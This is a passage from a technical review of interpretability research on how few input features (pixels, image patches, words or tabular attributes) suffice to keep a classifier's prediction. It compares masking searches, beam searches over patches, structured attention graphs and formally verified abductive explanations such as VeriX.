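This is weaker evidence than it seems. ResNet20 was more accurate with the 5% of pixels that ResNet18 had chosen (94.9%) than with complete photographs (92.5%). Masking can't add information about a photograph, so the extra accuracy must have come from the choice of pixels. ResNet18 had access to the whole image and chose the pixels that supported its own prediction. The new networks could probably learn to infer that prediction from which pixels were chosen, even when the prediction was wrong. This would explain why accuracy depended mainly on which network had chosen the pixels and hardly at all on which network used them.

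The random pixels avoid this problem because no network chose them. New networks trained on them were right about half the time, five times as often as guessing. Scattered pixels in CIFAR-10 images therefore contain useful information, but much less than the 5% results suggest.

On ImageNet, the choice of pixels mattered less. A new Inception v3 was 71.4% accurate with a chosen tenth of the pixels and 64.5% with a random tenth. The correct class was among its top five guesses slightly more often with the random tenth (85.4% against 83.7%).

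The sets are also specific to one trained network. A second ResNet18, trained on the same data but with different random starting weights, classified only 25.8% of the first one's 5% images correctly, compared with 94.8% for the first. If the images contained patterns that any good classifier uses, the second network's accuracy should have been higher. Carter and colleagues suggest instead that the dataset contains many different patterns and that each network learns to rely on some of them. The masking explanation fits the result just as well, because random starting weights also affect how a network responds to strange inputs.

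The evidence for a shared pattern is stronger with text. Feng and colleagues gave 150 of their reduced SNLI examples to a model with a different design, and it made the same prediction 81.3% of the time, compared with about a third by chance. They also mention earlier work in which models learned SNLI without seeing the first sentence, because the wording of the second often indicates the answer. A word such as "dancing" may therefore be real evidence in this dataset, even though a person can infer very little from it.

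Feng and colleagues mainly blame overconfidence, since nobody had trained the models to be unsure about meaningless text. Carter and colleagues checked a version of this explanation by calibrating their networks, adjusting the confidence values to match how often the networks are right. The average set grew from 2.4% to 2.9% of the image for ResNet20 and from 2.5% to 3.5% for ResNet18. For VGG16 it grew to 8.3%, but only 23 images still reached the threshold. Poor calibration therefore accounts for some of the small sets, but even after calibration the sets were far too small for people to read.

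Neither explanation accounts for everything. Another useful test would be to run the same search for a class the network rejected. If it found equally small sets for "frog" in a photograph of a ship, the set for "ship" would explain very little about why the network chose that class.

### Changing the model so that it needs more

The number of features a model needs depends partly on how it was trained, not just on the task. Feng and colleagues trained their models further with an added objective that rewarded uncertainty on reduced texts. Accuracy on full texts hardly changed, but the average reduced SQuAD question grew from 2.3 words to 5.0. The Tesla question, previously reduced to "did", now shrank only to "spend Astor money on?" People's scores on reduced texts rose from 31.7 to 51.6 on SQuAD and from 40.6 to 51.9 on VQA, but remained far below their scores on the full texts.

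Carter and colleagues tried two remedies for images. The first was ensembling, which averages the outputs of several separately trained networks. An ensemble of five ResNet18s was 96.1% accurate, compared with 95.2% for a single network, and needed larger sets of pixels to keep its predictions. This may be because each network relies on different pixels, so a set must include enough pixels to support the prediction in several networks at once.

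The second remedy was input dropout, which sets a random 20% of the pixels to zero in both training and testing. It also led to larger sets. Accuracy fell by 1.0 to 2.6 percentage points on ordinary test images but rose by 5.3 to 6.3 points on blurred, noisy or otherwise corrupted ones.

Carter and colleagues count both remedies as partial successes because people recognise more when they can see more pixels. But they did not test people on the new sets. Participants were only 40% accurate with nearly a third of the pixels, so a modest increase from 2% or 3% of the pixels would probably not make the sets readable.

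### Newer models

Most of these models are old, and there is less evidence on newer designs. *Overinterpretation* includes an example from a vision transformer, a type of network that processes an image as a sequence of patches. The model was 83.9% accurate on ImageNet, and the sufficient set in the example also looked meaningless, but one example can't show how common this is.

In *Do Pre-trained Language Models Indeed Understand Software Engineering Tasks?*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2022) studied the language models BERT, GPT and XLNet on tasks such as finding code that matches a description. They report that BERT kept more than 90% of its performance at a masking rate of 80%. They also trained models on masked data, so this is weaker evidence about how much of the input an ordinary model needs.

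In *EXP-CAM*, Suhail, Anand and Sethi (2025) looked for small sets of pixels that keep the predictions of several image classifiers, including a vision transformer. For each photograph, they trained a small network to produce a mask that keeps the prediction and hides as much of the image as possible. They also required the prediction to stay the same when random noise replaced the hidden pixels, which makes the result less dependent on one replacement colour. In a photograph of a dog, about 5% of the pixels were enough, and the classifier's confidence rose from 0.26 to 0.53.

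Unlike the CIFAR-10 sets, this set was mostly on the dog and formed connected patches. In another photograph, the mask included the dog's leash, which suggests that the classifier had learned to associate leashes with dogs. These sets are readable because Suhail and colleagues added a penalty for scattered pixels. Without it, the masks often broke up into isolated specks. The researchers adjusted the penalties for individual photographs and show only a few examples, so it isn't clear how often a small, readable set exists. Where one does, it may be only one of many sufficient sets, and the user sees it because the method penalizes scattered pixels.

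## Finding all the small sets of image regions that keep a prediction

An image has far fewer combinations of patches than of pixels, so a search over patches can look for several sufficient sets in the same photograph. Shitole, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Structured Attention Graphs for Understanding Deep Image Classifications*, divided photographs into a 7 × 7 grid of patches and searched for minimal sets of patches that keep the prediction. They counted a set as sufficient if the classifier, given only those patches, assigns the original class at least 90% of its original probability. If the classifier assigns "goldfinch" a probability of 0.80 for the whole photograph, it must assign at least 0.72 for the patches alone.

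### How the beam search works

The 49 patches have about 563 trillion subsets, including 8.2 billion sets of exactly ten, which is too many to test. Shitole and colleagues therefore used a beam search, which builds sets one patch at a time and keeps only a fixed number of the most promising ones, called the beam width, after each step. A heatmap, which scores each part of the image for importance, guides the search.

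Suppose a classifier gives a photograph a 0.90 probability of being a cat, so a set of patches has to keep that probability at 0.81 or higher. The table gives invented probabilities for four of the photograph's patches.

| Visible patches | Probability |
|---|---|
| eye | 0.40 |
| ear | 0.35 |
| stripes | 0.30 |
| tail | 0.10 |
| eye, ear | 0.70 |
| eye, stripes | 0.84 |
| eye, tail | 0.45 |
| ear, stripes | 0.60 |
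| ear, tail | 0.83 |
| stripes, tail | 0.82 |

With a beam width of one, the search keeps only the eye after the first step, so the only pair it finds is {eye, stripes}. With a width of two, it also keeps the ear and finds {ear, tail}. It finds {stripes, tail} only with a width of three or more, because neither patch scores highly by itself. A beam search can therefore find many of the sufficient sets, but it isn't guaranteed to find all of them.

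A beam search can find sets that share features, such as {eye, stripes} and {stripes, tail}. The backward selection of Carter and colleagues finds only sets with no features in common, because it masks each set before looking for the next.

On real photographs, raising the beam width from 3 to 15 increased the average number of non-overlapping sets only from 1.72 to 1.87 for VGG, a convolutional network from 2014. The search time rose from 11 to 28 seconds per image. Grad-CAM, a common heatmap method, took about three seconds.

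### How many patches a prediction needs

For about 80% of ImageNet photographs, the beam search found a set of at most ten patches (about 20% of the picture) that was sufficient for VGG. Choosing ten patches from a heatmap was sufficient for only about 50% of the photographs, whether the heatmap came from Grad-CAM or from I-GOS, which searches for the regions whose removal lowers the probability most. So roughly three photographs in ten had a sufficient set of ten patches that the heatmap methods did not find.

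The other 20% of photographs needed between 11 and 49 patches, more than most explanation tools would show. Even ten patches is a generous limit, since LIME usually shows five of about 100 segments, which cover roughly 5% of a picture.

These results come from replacing the hidden patches with zeros. When Shitole and colleagues used a heavily blurred copy of the photograph instead, small sets were enough for more of the images. They suspect that blank patches create false edges that confuse the classifier. But a blurred background can contain evidence for the class. In a 2021 review, *From Heatmaps to Structured Explanations of Image Classifiers*, the same research group warns that the blurring in some earlier work left too much information, and recommends checking that the fully blurred image gets a probability close to zero.

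### How many sets an image has

Shitole and colleagues conclude that an image has on average about two sufficient sets if the sets cannot overlap, and about five if they can share one patch. The paper and the review give different percentages for images with only one such set.

| Where the figure comes from | Patches that sets may share | Reported result | Images with only one set |
|---|---|---|---|
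| Paper, average counts | 0 | mean 1.87, most common number 2 | at most 50% |
| Paper, percentages | 0 | 79% have one set | 79% |
| Paper, average counts | 1 | mean 4.51, most common number 3 | at most 50% |
| Paper, percentages | 1 | 59% have one set | 59% |
| Review | 1 | about 30% have more than one | about 70% |

The "at most 50%" follows from the most common number of sets per image. If more images have two sets than one, the images with one set can't be a majority.

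The averages and the percentages can't both describe the same counts. If 79% of images had one set, the other 21% would have to average about five non-overlapping sets to bring the overall mean to 1.87. The variance would then be at least 2.8, but the paper reports 1.01. The figures for sets that share a patch are inconsistent in the same way.

Some of the difference may come from the choice of images, since the review mentions 5,000 and the paper 50,000. The averages of two and five could therefore be misleading if quoted alone. Even by the lowest figures, about a fifth of the images have several separate sets, and about 30% have several nearly separate ones. It remains unclear whether most images have more than one set.

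*How many views does your deep neural network use for prediction?* (Kawano, Kutsuna and Sano, 2024) counts non-overlapping sets with a different method and an easier test, which requires only that the predicted class stays the same. The method divides the image into 16 segments, removes the one that affects the prediction least, and divides what is left into 16 new segments. It repeats this until removing any segment would change the class, then hides the set it has found and searches the rest of the image for another.

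In one photograph, the method found six sets of regions that each made ResNet-101, a convolutional network, predict "Egyptian cat". One set contained an eye and the stripes on the face, another contained an ear, and a third contained the stripes on the body. When all six sets were hidden, the network predicted a kind of butterfly.

Predictions with more sets were also more likely to be correct. Across ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, accuracy was 53.8% when the method found one set, 80.8% with two, 90.5% with five and 93.7% with ten or more. Among photographs that the network classified as "pizza", those with more than five sets showed typical pizzas with tomato sauce and toppings, while those with one set included plainer pizzas and things that were not pizzas.

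Kawano and colleagues suggest that networks perform well partly because several views support their predictions. The correlation could also arise because a prediction that scores well above the alternatives holds up under more kinds of masking. In either case, having only one small sufficient set is not a good sign. Here it went with a much higher risk of error than having six, even though a single short explanation looks tidier.

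The size of a set is harder to interpret. *I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong* (Kelly, Chanchal and Blake, 2025) found that misclassified images tend to have larger minimal sets of pixels than correctly classified ones. Carter and colleagues found the opposite on CIFAR-10. The two studies used different networks, and until someone explains the disagreement, set size is not a reliable sign of misclassification.

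### Thirteen networks compared

In *Comparing the Decision-Making Mechanisms by Transformers and CNNs via Explanation Methods*, Jiang, Khorram and Li (2022) ran the beam search on 13 networks, using 5,000 ImageNet photographs, the same 7 × 7 grid and the same 90% requirement. They hid patches by replacing them with a blurred copy. The table shows nine of the networks. The last column counts the partly sufficient subsets, which are smaller sets inside a sufficient set that keep at least 50% of the original probability.

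| Network | Type | Sets per image | Patches per set | Partly sufficient subsets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | older convolutional | 6.9 | 7.2 | 330 |
| ResNet50 | older convolutional | 6.8 | 7.3 | 297 |
| ResNet50-C2 | convolutional, newer training | 11.0 | 5.9 | 569 |
| ConvNeXt-T | convolutional, design ideas from transformers | 10.3 | 6.1 | 5,360 |
| Swin-T | transformer | 8.9 | 8.0 | 7,268 |
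| Nest-T | transformer | 7.2 | 8.8 | 6,006 |
| DeiT-S | transformer | 9.0 | 7.7 | 2,408 |
| DeiT-S-distilled | distilled transformer | 10.2 | 5.8 | 468 |
| LeViT-256 | distilled transformer | 12.6 | 5.5 | 254 |

The average set had between 5.5 and 8.8 patches, depending on the network, so the networks needed roughly similar amounts of the picture. The number of patches varied a lot between images. Two patches were enough for up to 20% of the images with the newer convolutional networks and the distilled transformers, but for only about 10% with the other transformers.

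The number of sets per image is much higher than in the earlier study, probably because the rule on overlap is looser. In one of Jiang and colleagues' plots, two sets can share up to half their patches. An image has no single correct number of explanations, because the number depends on how different two sets must be to count separately.

Training had about as much effect as the type of network. ResNet50-C2 has the same basic design as ResNet50 but was trained with newer methods, which reduced the average set size from 7.3 patches to 5.9 and raised the average number of sets from 6.8 to 11.0. Distillation, in which one network learns to imitate another, had a similar effect. DeiT-S needed 7.7 patches after ordinary training and 5.8 after learning from a convolutional network.

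Jiang and colleagues tested whether different networks rely on the same regions by using one network's heatmaps to choose which parts of an image to reveal to another. They scored the results on a scale where 0 is the network's average confidence on fully blurred images and 1 is its average confidence on complete ones. VGG19 scored 0.94 with its own regions but 0.65 with ConvNeXt-T's, while ConvNeXt-T scored 0.82 with VGG19's. The researchers infer that older networks use fewer features, and that newer networks tend to use those features as well as others. A set of patches that is enough for a new network may therefore not be enough for an old one, though regions seem to carry over between networks better than the tiny pixel sets from CIFAR-10 did.

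### Compositional and disjunctive behaviour

The largest differences in the table are in the last column. Swin-T had 22 times as many partly sufficient subsets as VGG19, although its sets were less than one patch larger on average.

Jiang and colleagues use these counts to distinguish two kinds of behaviour. A network is compositional if it bases its confidence on many patches, so that losing one lowers the probability only a little. It is disjunctive if any of several small combinations of patches is enough, as in a logical OR. Losing one patch from a combination may then lower the probability a lot, but the network can still recognise the object from another.

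Suppose two networks each have a sufficient set of four patches. In the compositional network, any three of them keep 75% of the original probability, any two keep 55% and one keeps 30%. The set then has ten partly sufficient subsets, four with three patches and six with two. In the disjunctive network, removing any one patch leaves only 35% of the original probability, so the set has no partly sufficient subsets. Both networks would produce the same explanation, "these four patches are enough", even though covering one patch would lower the probability much more in the disjunctive network.

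These counts exaggerate differences in size, because larger sets have far more subsets. A set of eight patches contains 254 smaller ones, and a set of 15 contains 32,766, so a few images with very large sets can dominate the average. But average size can't fully explain the counts, because ConvNeXt-T's sets were about as small as those of ResNet50-C2, and it had more than nine times as many partly sufficient subsets.

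### The effect of normalisation

To find the cause, Jiang and colleagues trained versions of ConvNeXt-T and Swin-T with some design features changed. Shrinking the area that certain layers take in at once reduced the number of partly sufficient subsets by about 40%, and changing the normalisation had a larger effect.

Normalisation layers rescale a network's internal values to keep them in a workable range. Batch normalisation rescales each channel (one of the features the network has learned to detect) separately. Layer normalisation rescales all the channels of an image together, and group normalisation rescales them in groups. The table compares three versions of ConvNeXt-T, all with the smaller area.

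| Normalisation | Accuracy | Sets per image | Patches per set | Partly sufficient subsets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer | 81.3% | 9.3 | 6.6 | 3,090 |
| Group | 82.0% | 6.6 | 8.0 | 7,477 |
| Batch | 80.8% | 9.3 | 6.5 | 673 |

Switching from layer to batch normalisation removed 78% of the partly sufficient subsets, the same share as in Swin-T. In ConvNeXt-T, the switch hardly changed the number or size of the sufficient sets, but it changed how fast the probability falls when patches are missing. A list of sufficient patches doesn't show this change.

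Jiang and colleagues think that batch normalisation lets a few channels dominate the prediction because it doesn't scale the channels relative to each other. This fits their measurements, in which the strongest channels stood out much more in the versions with batch normalisation. They do not claim either behaviour is better. Compositional networks might be harder to fool by altering a few local features, while disjunctive ones might give steadier predictions when something blocks part of the view.

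The researchers also trained several of the networks three times each, with different random starting values. The main differences between the networks remained statistically significant, but some counts varied considerably between runs. For DeiT-S, the standard deviation of the number of partly sufficient subsets was about a third of the average. Changing the masking had a larger effect. When the researchers replaced hidden patches with plain grey instead of blurring them, Swin-T's partly sufficient subsets fell from 7,268 to 1,374 and ConvNeXt-T's from 5,360 to 769. Both still had several times as many as ResNet50, which had 234. However, Swin-T needed more patches than ResNet50 with blurring (8.0 against 7.3) and fewer with grey (7.0 against 7.7). The evidence that some networks are more compositional is therefore stronger than the evidence for any ranking of how many patches they need.

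### Showing several sets to people

A list of every sufficient set would overwhelm most users, so Shitole and colleagues developed a diagram called the structured attention graph. The top of the diagram shows up to three sets, chosen to overlap as little as possible. Below each one are the sets that remain after removing one patch, then two, with the classifier's probability for each. A branch ends when the probability falls below 40%.

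The graph can help trace a mistake. VGG labelled a photograph of a seashore "shopping cart", apparently because a fence on the coast resembled one. With only the fence visible, the probability of "shopping cart" was 52%. With the fence and its reflection in the water, it was more than 83%, but the reflection alone was not enough. A list of the two regions would not show this difference between them.

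The researchers tested the graphs on 100 people. In the main comparison, 60 engineering students each saw one kind of explanation, either a graph or a heatmap from Grad-CAM or I-GOS. For each of ten photographs, they saw two partly hidden versions and had to predict which one the classifier would give the higher probability for its original class. Neither version appeared in the graph. Students with graphs averaged 8.6 correct answers out of 10, compared with 5.4 for I-GOS and 5.3 for Grad-CAM. Guessing would average 5. Only the students with graphs were more confident when they were right than when they were wrong.

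The other 40 participants used reduced versions of the graph. One showed only the sufficient sets at the top, and the other didn't highlight the parts most relevant to each answer. Both groups did significantly worse than people with the full graph, so the benefit didn't come only from seeing several sufficient sets. It also helped to see how the probability changed as patches were removed and to have the relevant parts highlighted.

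According to *From Heatmaps to Structured Explanations of Image Classifiers*, an earlier design did not improve people's predictions, although people using it spent 140% more time than people with no explanation. People using the final design spent 70% more time. The highlighting cut response times by 30% and raised accuracy from 66% to 86%.

People did slightly worse with the heatmaps than with no explanation at all. According to the review, the heatmaps may have led them to concentrate on one region when the classifier could use others. But the test suited the graphs particularly well. The review describes it as a test on images with several explanations, and the questions were about partly hidden images, which is the information the graphs contain. The results show that a single heatmap is a poor guide to what the classifier does with such images, but not how much a graph would help people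 when a photograph has only one sufficient set or when they have other questions about the classifier.

### Turning patches into named parts

The sets found by a beam search can also help describe how a classifier recognises a whole class. Rathore and Tadepalli (2025), in *Generating Part-Based Global Explanations Via Correspondence*, kept the 90% requirement but replaced the square grid with segments that follow the edges in the image. They then named each segment after an object part, so a set might become {head, wing, beak}.

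They labelled the parts by hand in only a small share of the images, 15% for their collections of birds and cars. To name the segments of an unlabelled image, their system finds a similar labelled image and matches segments between the two by comparing features inside a neural network. On a collection of 158 classes where the correct labels were known, it named 84% of the segments correctly. If errors were independent, all three names in a set of three segments would be correct only about 60% of the time.

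The system next looks for the set of part names that accounts for the most images of a class, then the one that accounts for the most of the remaining images, and so on. The result is a list of alternatives, such as "head and wing, or head and tail". Rathore and Tadepalli built the lists from 70% of the images in each class and measured how many of the other 30% they accounted for.

Because an image has several sufficient sets, this approach can pick the one that also works for many other images. The result is a more general description than one image could give, but the approach also removes unusual sets, including any that reveal an odd dependence on one photograph's background. When the researchers tried rules about spatial relations, such as "head above body", they left out relations involving the background because they found them uninformative. Relations involving the background would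 be among the most useful for someone checking whether a bird classifier relies on water or sky.

Coverage also doesn't show that a rule distinguishes one class from another. Many birds have a visible head and wing, and Rathore and Tadepalli acknowledge that the same explanation may hold for several classes. The patches were sufficient because of how the head and wing looked in that photograph, which the words "head" and "wing" don't describe.

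### What a single explanation hides

In *Multiple Different Black Box Explanations for Image Classifiers*, Chockler, Kelly and Kroening (2023) argue that giving only one explanation severely limits insight into a classifier and makes errors harder to detect. Their tool, MULTEX, also searches for several explanations of each image. They report that it found more explanations than existing tools did across three models and three datasets.

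*From Heatmaps to Structured Explanations of Image Classifiers* describes a network, trained on more than 10,000 chest X-rays to detect COVID-19, that sometimes relied on characters printed on the image. For some patients, the printed character was enough for a positive prediction even with the chest blurred. Grad-CAM's coarse heatmap highlighted only the chest area. If the chest was also sufficient in some of those images, an explanation showing only the chest would have passed a sufficiency test and looked medically sensible, but it would have hidden the network's reliance on printed characters.

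A single set also gives a poor idea of what it would take to change the prediction. When an image has several separate sufficient sets, hiding all of one can leave the prediction unchanged, as in the five-feature example. *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification* (2025) proves a counterpart for masked images of Ignatiev and colleagues' theorem that every sufficient set overlaps with every prediction-changing set. The proof applies to monotonic classifiers, for which revealing more of the image never undoes the prediction.

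Real networks are not fully monotonic, so the theorem is only an approximate guide to them. Jiang and colleagues show cases where a few patches produce a more confident prediction than the whole image.

The remove test partly checks for other sufficient sets. If the probability stays above the 90% threshold with the listed patches hidden, the rest of the image contains at least one other sufficient set, and the tool should report this. If the probability falls below the threshold, there may still be other sufficient sets that share patches with the listed one. For instance, if two sets both include a bird's eye, hiding the eye would make both fail, and the user would not learn that the classifier could have combined the eye with other patches.

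## Proving that a set of features is sufficient

The searches described so far test a set of features by masking the rest of the input in one or two ways, such as replacing it with zeros or blurring it. A set that passes might still fail if the masked part contained something else, and a few more trials can't rule that out. Some researchers therefore look for a proof that the prediction stays the same whatever values the other features take.

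Let f be the classifier and v the input. A set S is sufficient in this strict sense when

f(x) = f(v) for every possible input x that agrees with v on all the features in S.

If removing any feature from S would break the guarantee, S is an abductive explanation.

### A proof by deletion

*Locally-Minimal Probabilistic Explanations* (Izza, Meel and Marques-Silva, 2023) uses a small decision tree as its running example. The tree below has the same structure but uses invented loan decisions instead of abstract features. Its features are the type of loan (car, study, business or mortgage), the applicant's income (bands 1 to 5) and their debt (bands 1 to 4).

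- For a mortgage, it approves applicants with income in band 4 or 5 and refuses the rest.
- For any other loan, it refuses applicants with income in band 1 or debt in band 4 and approves the rest.

Suppose someone with income in band 4 and debt in band 1 applies for a mortgage, and the tree approves. A masking test might keep only the income and fill in typical values for the rest, such as a car loan and debt in band 2. The tree still approves, so income alone passes the test. But income in band 4 doesn't guarantee approval, because the tree refuses a car loan to someone with the same income but debt in band 4.

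The deletion algorithm finds a set of features that guarantees the prediction. It starts with every feature fixed at the applicant's value and frees them one at a time. Each time, a solver searches for a counterexample, an input that matches the applicant on the features still fixed but gets a different prediction. The algorithm fixes the feature again if the solver finds one, and leaves it free if the solver proves that none exists.

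| Feature to free | Features still fixed | Counterexample | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| loan type | income, debt | none | stays free |
| income | debt | car loan, income in band 1 | fixed again |
| debt | income | car loan, debt in band 4 | fixed again |

The explanation is {income, debt}. If the algorithm tries removing debt first, it returns {loan type, income} instead, because the tree ignores debt for mortgages. Both sets are minimal.

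One check per feature is enough, because freeing more features can only make a counterexample easier to find. An input with d features therefore takes d checks, whereas the backward selection of Carter and colleagues takes d(d + 1)/2 runs of the classifier. But each check covers every possible value of the free features, so it is much harder than a single run.

For a decision tree, the solver only has to look for a branch that is compatible with the fixed features and ends in a different prediction. For larger models, researchers translate the whole classifier into logical or arithmetic constraints. For the usual kinds of neural network, each check is an NP-complete problem, so all known algorithms take a very long time in the worst case.

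A guarantee may require every feature, even in a tiny model. If someone with income in band 3 and debt in band 1 gets a car loan, changing any one of the three features could lead to a refusal, so the only abductive explanation contains all three.

### Guaranteed explanations of network alarms

Some larger models do have short proofs. In *Feature Attribution in 5G Intrusion Detection*, Uccello and Nadjm-Tehrani (2025) trained XGBoost, a model that combines many decision trees, to detect attacks on 5G mobile networks. They used VoTE-XAI, which applies the deletion algorithm to such models, to explain 268 correct alarms from three datasets. For comparison, they counted the features with a positive score from SHAP, a popular method that divides the model's output among the features.

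| Dataset | Features available | Features in one abductive explanation | Features with a positive SHAP score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5G-NIDD | 92 | 6–15 | 20–25 |
| MSA | 478 | 27–41 | 59–90 |
| PFCP | 83 | 4–6 | 16–20 |

On PFCP, four to six features guarantee the alarm whatever values the other features take. This is the strongest form of the claim that a few features are enough, and the proof took about a thousandth of a second. On MSA, the explanations contain 27 features, which is less than a tenth of the total but far more than the four or five interacting variables that people seem able to follow. The SHAP column is a loose comparison, because SHAP isn't designed to find sufficient sets and the researchers counted even tiny positive scores.

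A single alarm often had hundreds of abductive explanations. Listing them all took between half a second and nine seconds per alarm on the two smaller datasets. On MSA it took about 17 hours on average for one type of attack, so the researchers stopped each search after an hour.

The full list of explanations contains information that a single explanation doesn't. In 5G-NIDD, the flow's sequence number appeared in every abductive explanation for seven of the eight types of attack, and in 85% of them for the eighth. By the theorem of Ignatiev and colleagues, a feature that belongs to every minimal sufficient set can flip the prediction by itself. Someone could therefore cancel any alarm for those seven types by changing only the sequence number. A sequence number seems more like bookkeeping than evidence of an attack, so the detector may have learned something about how the data were recorded.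 The proofs are correct either way, because they concern what the model does, not whether the features it uses are good evidence.

### VeriX and small changes to every other pixel

Neural networks are harder. Wu, Wu and Barrett (2022), in *VERIX*, mention that earlier proofs covered only very simple ones, such as a network with one hidden layer of 15 or 20 neurons that told two handwritten digits apart. Their own system, VeriX, handles larger networks by proving less. It guarantees that

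f(x') = f(x) for every x' that agrees with x on S and differs by at most ε in every other pixel.

All the other pixels may change at once, but each can change only slightly from its original value. VeriX uses the deletion algorithm, and a program called Marabou checks the network at each step. VeriX frees the least sensitive pixels first, which tends to leave a smaller set of kept pixels. For every pixel it keeps, it also returns the counterexample, an altered image that the network classifies differently.

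In one example, the explanation of a handwritten "2" included black background pixels as well as parts of the white digit. White pixels at the left or in the middle could have made the digit look like a 0 or a 3, so the network also relied on their absence. A test that masks the background with black can't reveal this, because those pixels are already black.

With ε at 5% of the brightness range, explanations of handwritten digits from MNIST averaged 181 pixels, or 23% of the image, and took about three minutes to compute. For traffic signs from the GTSRB collection, the researchers had to reduce ε to 0.5%. Those explanations averaged 357 pixels and took about 14 minutes.

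The size of a VeriX explanation depends heavily on ε. For one handwritten "0", changing any combination of pixels by up to 1% could not alter the prediction, so the empty set was sufficient. As ε grew, VeriX had to fix more pixels. A VeriX explanation might also fail the tests in earlier sections, since replacing a white pixel with mid-grey changes it by about 50%, ten times as much as the guarantee for MNIST allows.

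Wu and colleagues compared their method with Anchors, a method by Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin that looks for segments that keep the prediction with high probability. They placed the segments chosen by Anchors on top of other images from the same dataset and checked whether the prediction ever changed. For MNIST, 85 of 100 explanations kept the prediction on all of the first 10 images, but only 37 kept it on all 1,000. For traffic signs, the number fell from 72 to 15.

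These results show that a few successful trials prove little. But the test is much stricter than Anchors' guarantee, since a set that kept the prediction 99% of the time would almost certainly fail at least once in 1,000 trials. Wu and colleagues list VeriX as 100% robust in the same table, but that figure refers to changes of at most ε, not to entirely new backgrounds.

### How much of an image a proof needs

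Wu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Better Verified Explanations with Applications to Incorrectness and Out-of-Distribution Detection*, introduced a faster version, VeriX+. It calculates how much a change of ε in each pixel could lower the score of the predicted class, and uses the result to choose a better order for checking the pixels. It also checks them in batches instead of one by one. The table gives the average number of pixels for two kinds of network on each dataset, using the VeriX+ settings that produced the smallest sets.

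| Dataset | Network | ε | VeriX | VeriX+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | fully connected | 5% | 187 | 179 |
| MNIST | convolutional | 5% | 106 | 101 |
| GTSRB | fully connected | 1% | 529 | 333 |
| GTSRB | convolutional | 1% | 569 | 355 |
| CIFAR-10 | fully connected | 1% | 589 | 466 |
| CIFAR-10 | convolutional | 1% | 665 | 553 |

The most striking results are on CIFAR-10, where VeriX+ had to fix around half of the 1,024 pixels, even though the others could change by only 1%. Carter and colleagues found sets averaging only 22 to 26 pixels on the same dataset. Part of the gap may come from the different networks, but the criteria are also very different. Carter and colleagues needed only one masked image that kept the prediction, while VeriX+ has to rule out every combination of small changes that would alter it, including patterns that would never occur in a photograph.

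The VeriX+ sets are minimal but not necessarily the smallest, because the result depends on the order in which the pixels are checked. In the original VeriX tests on MNIST, checking the pixels in random order raised the average explanation size from 181 pixels to 294. With a faster checking program that sometimes returns "unknown", the average rose to 331, because VeriX had to keep every pixel it couldn't prove unnecessary. A long explanation may therefore reflect the limits of the checking program as well as the number of pixels the classifier relies on.

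The averages also leave out images for which the empty set is sufficient. These made up 4% of correctly classified digits for an ordinary MNIST network and 52% for a network trained to resist small malicious changes. For the remaining digits, the sufficient sets averaged 177 pixels for the ordinary network and 128 for the resistant one. Counting the omitted images as zero would lower the averages to about 170 and 61, making the difference between the networks much larger.

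Wu and colleagues also found that the ordinary network's wrong predictions needed 399 pixels on average, more than twice as many as its correct ones. This agrees with Kelly and colleagues but not with Carter and colleagues. The reason may be that wrong predictions tend to win by a narrow margin, so VeriX+ has to hold more pixels fixed to keep small changes from overturning them. A simple classifier that used both explanation size and the network's confidence could tell whether an MNIST prediction was right or wrong 82% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

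### Allowing a small error

If a guarantee requires too many features, researchers can require only a high probability that the prediction stays the same. A set S is sufficient in this sense if at least a share T of all possible inputs that agree with v on S get the same prediction as v. A minimal set of this kind is called a probabilistic abductive explanation. With T = 100%, it is an ordinary abductive explanation.

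The loan tree has only 80 possible applicants, so we can calculate the share for every set of features. The table shows these shares for the mortgage applicant with income in band 4 and the car-loan applicant with income in band 3. Both have debt in band 1.

| Features fixed | Mortgage applicant | Car-loan applicant |
|---|---|---|
| none | 55% | 55% |
| loan type | 40% | 60% |
| income | 81% | 56% |
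| debt | 70% | 70% |
| loan type, income | 100% | 75% |
| loan type, debt | 40% | 80% |
| income, debt | 100% | 75% |
| all three | 100% | 100% |

With T = 70%, debt alone is sufficient for the car-loan applicant's prediction, although a guarantee required all three features. But if the deletion algorithm tries removing debt first, it ends with {loan type, income}, which is also minimal but twice as large.

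Fixing another feature can also lower the share. For the mortgage applicant, debt alone gives 70%, but debt and loan type together give only 40%, because the tree's income requirement is stricter for mortgages. The deletion algorithm could therefore stop at a set from which it can't remove any single feature, even though it could remove two at once. Izza and colleagues report that this hardly ever happens with decision trees. In earlier experiments, 99.8% of the sets found this way were fully minimal, meaning that no feature or combination of features could be removed.

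They tested the method on networks that distinguish two handwritten digits, using images with only black and white pixels. For the digits 0 and 8, a guarantee took 28.8 pixels on average, and T = 99% took 10.1. The search took almost six minutes per image, and 11 of 100 tests ran out of time. For the six other pairs of digits, the averages were 19 to 30 pixels for a guarantee and 9 to 13 for T = 99%.

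The reduction was sometimes larger for random forests, which let many decision trees vote. On a dataset of radar signals with 34 features, the average fell from 21.5 features to 2.9 with T = 95%. For these models, the researchers estimated the share by testing random inputs. The number of inputs they need is

N ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²),

where ε is here the acceptable error in the estimate and δ the chance of exceeding it. An error of at most five percentage points with 95% confidence takes 738 inputs, however many features there are.

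### What the probability is taken over

The calculation behind "right 99% of the time" gives every possible input the same weight. For black-and-white images, this means making each free pixel black or white with equal probability, which produces static rather than handwriting. The result for the digits 0 and 8 means that the network almost always makes the same prediction when ten pixels are fixed and the rest are random. It doesn't show how often the network would do so for handwritten digits that share those ten pixels.

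The network also has to classify static as either "0" or "8". If it classified most static as "0" with no pixels fixed, fixing a few pixels of a "0" could raise that share to 99% without revealing much about how the network recognises the digit. A tool could check for this by reporting the share for the empty set, where no pixels are fixed, with almost no extra computation.

The same problem affects tabular data. In the loan example, fixing income gives the mortgage applicant 81% because a quarter of the possible applicants for other loans are in debt band 4. If half of the real applicants for other loans were in that band, the figure would be 62.5%. Wang, Khosravi and Van den Broeck avoid this problem by letting the other features vary as they do in the data, but this requires a model of the data, and the result depends on how accurate that model is.

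### When a short proof exists

How many features a guarantee requires is a property of the classifier and the input, whichever method searches for them. Complexity theorists call a set that guarantees the output a certificate. The certificate complexity of a function f at an input x is the size of the smallest one:

C(f, x) = the smallest |S| such that fixing x's values on S determines f.

The table gives C(f, x) for some simple functions of yes/no features, and the number of features needed when 99% of the possible inputs is enough.

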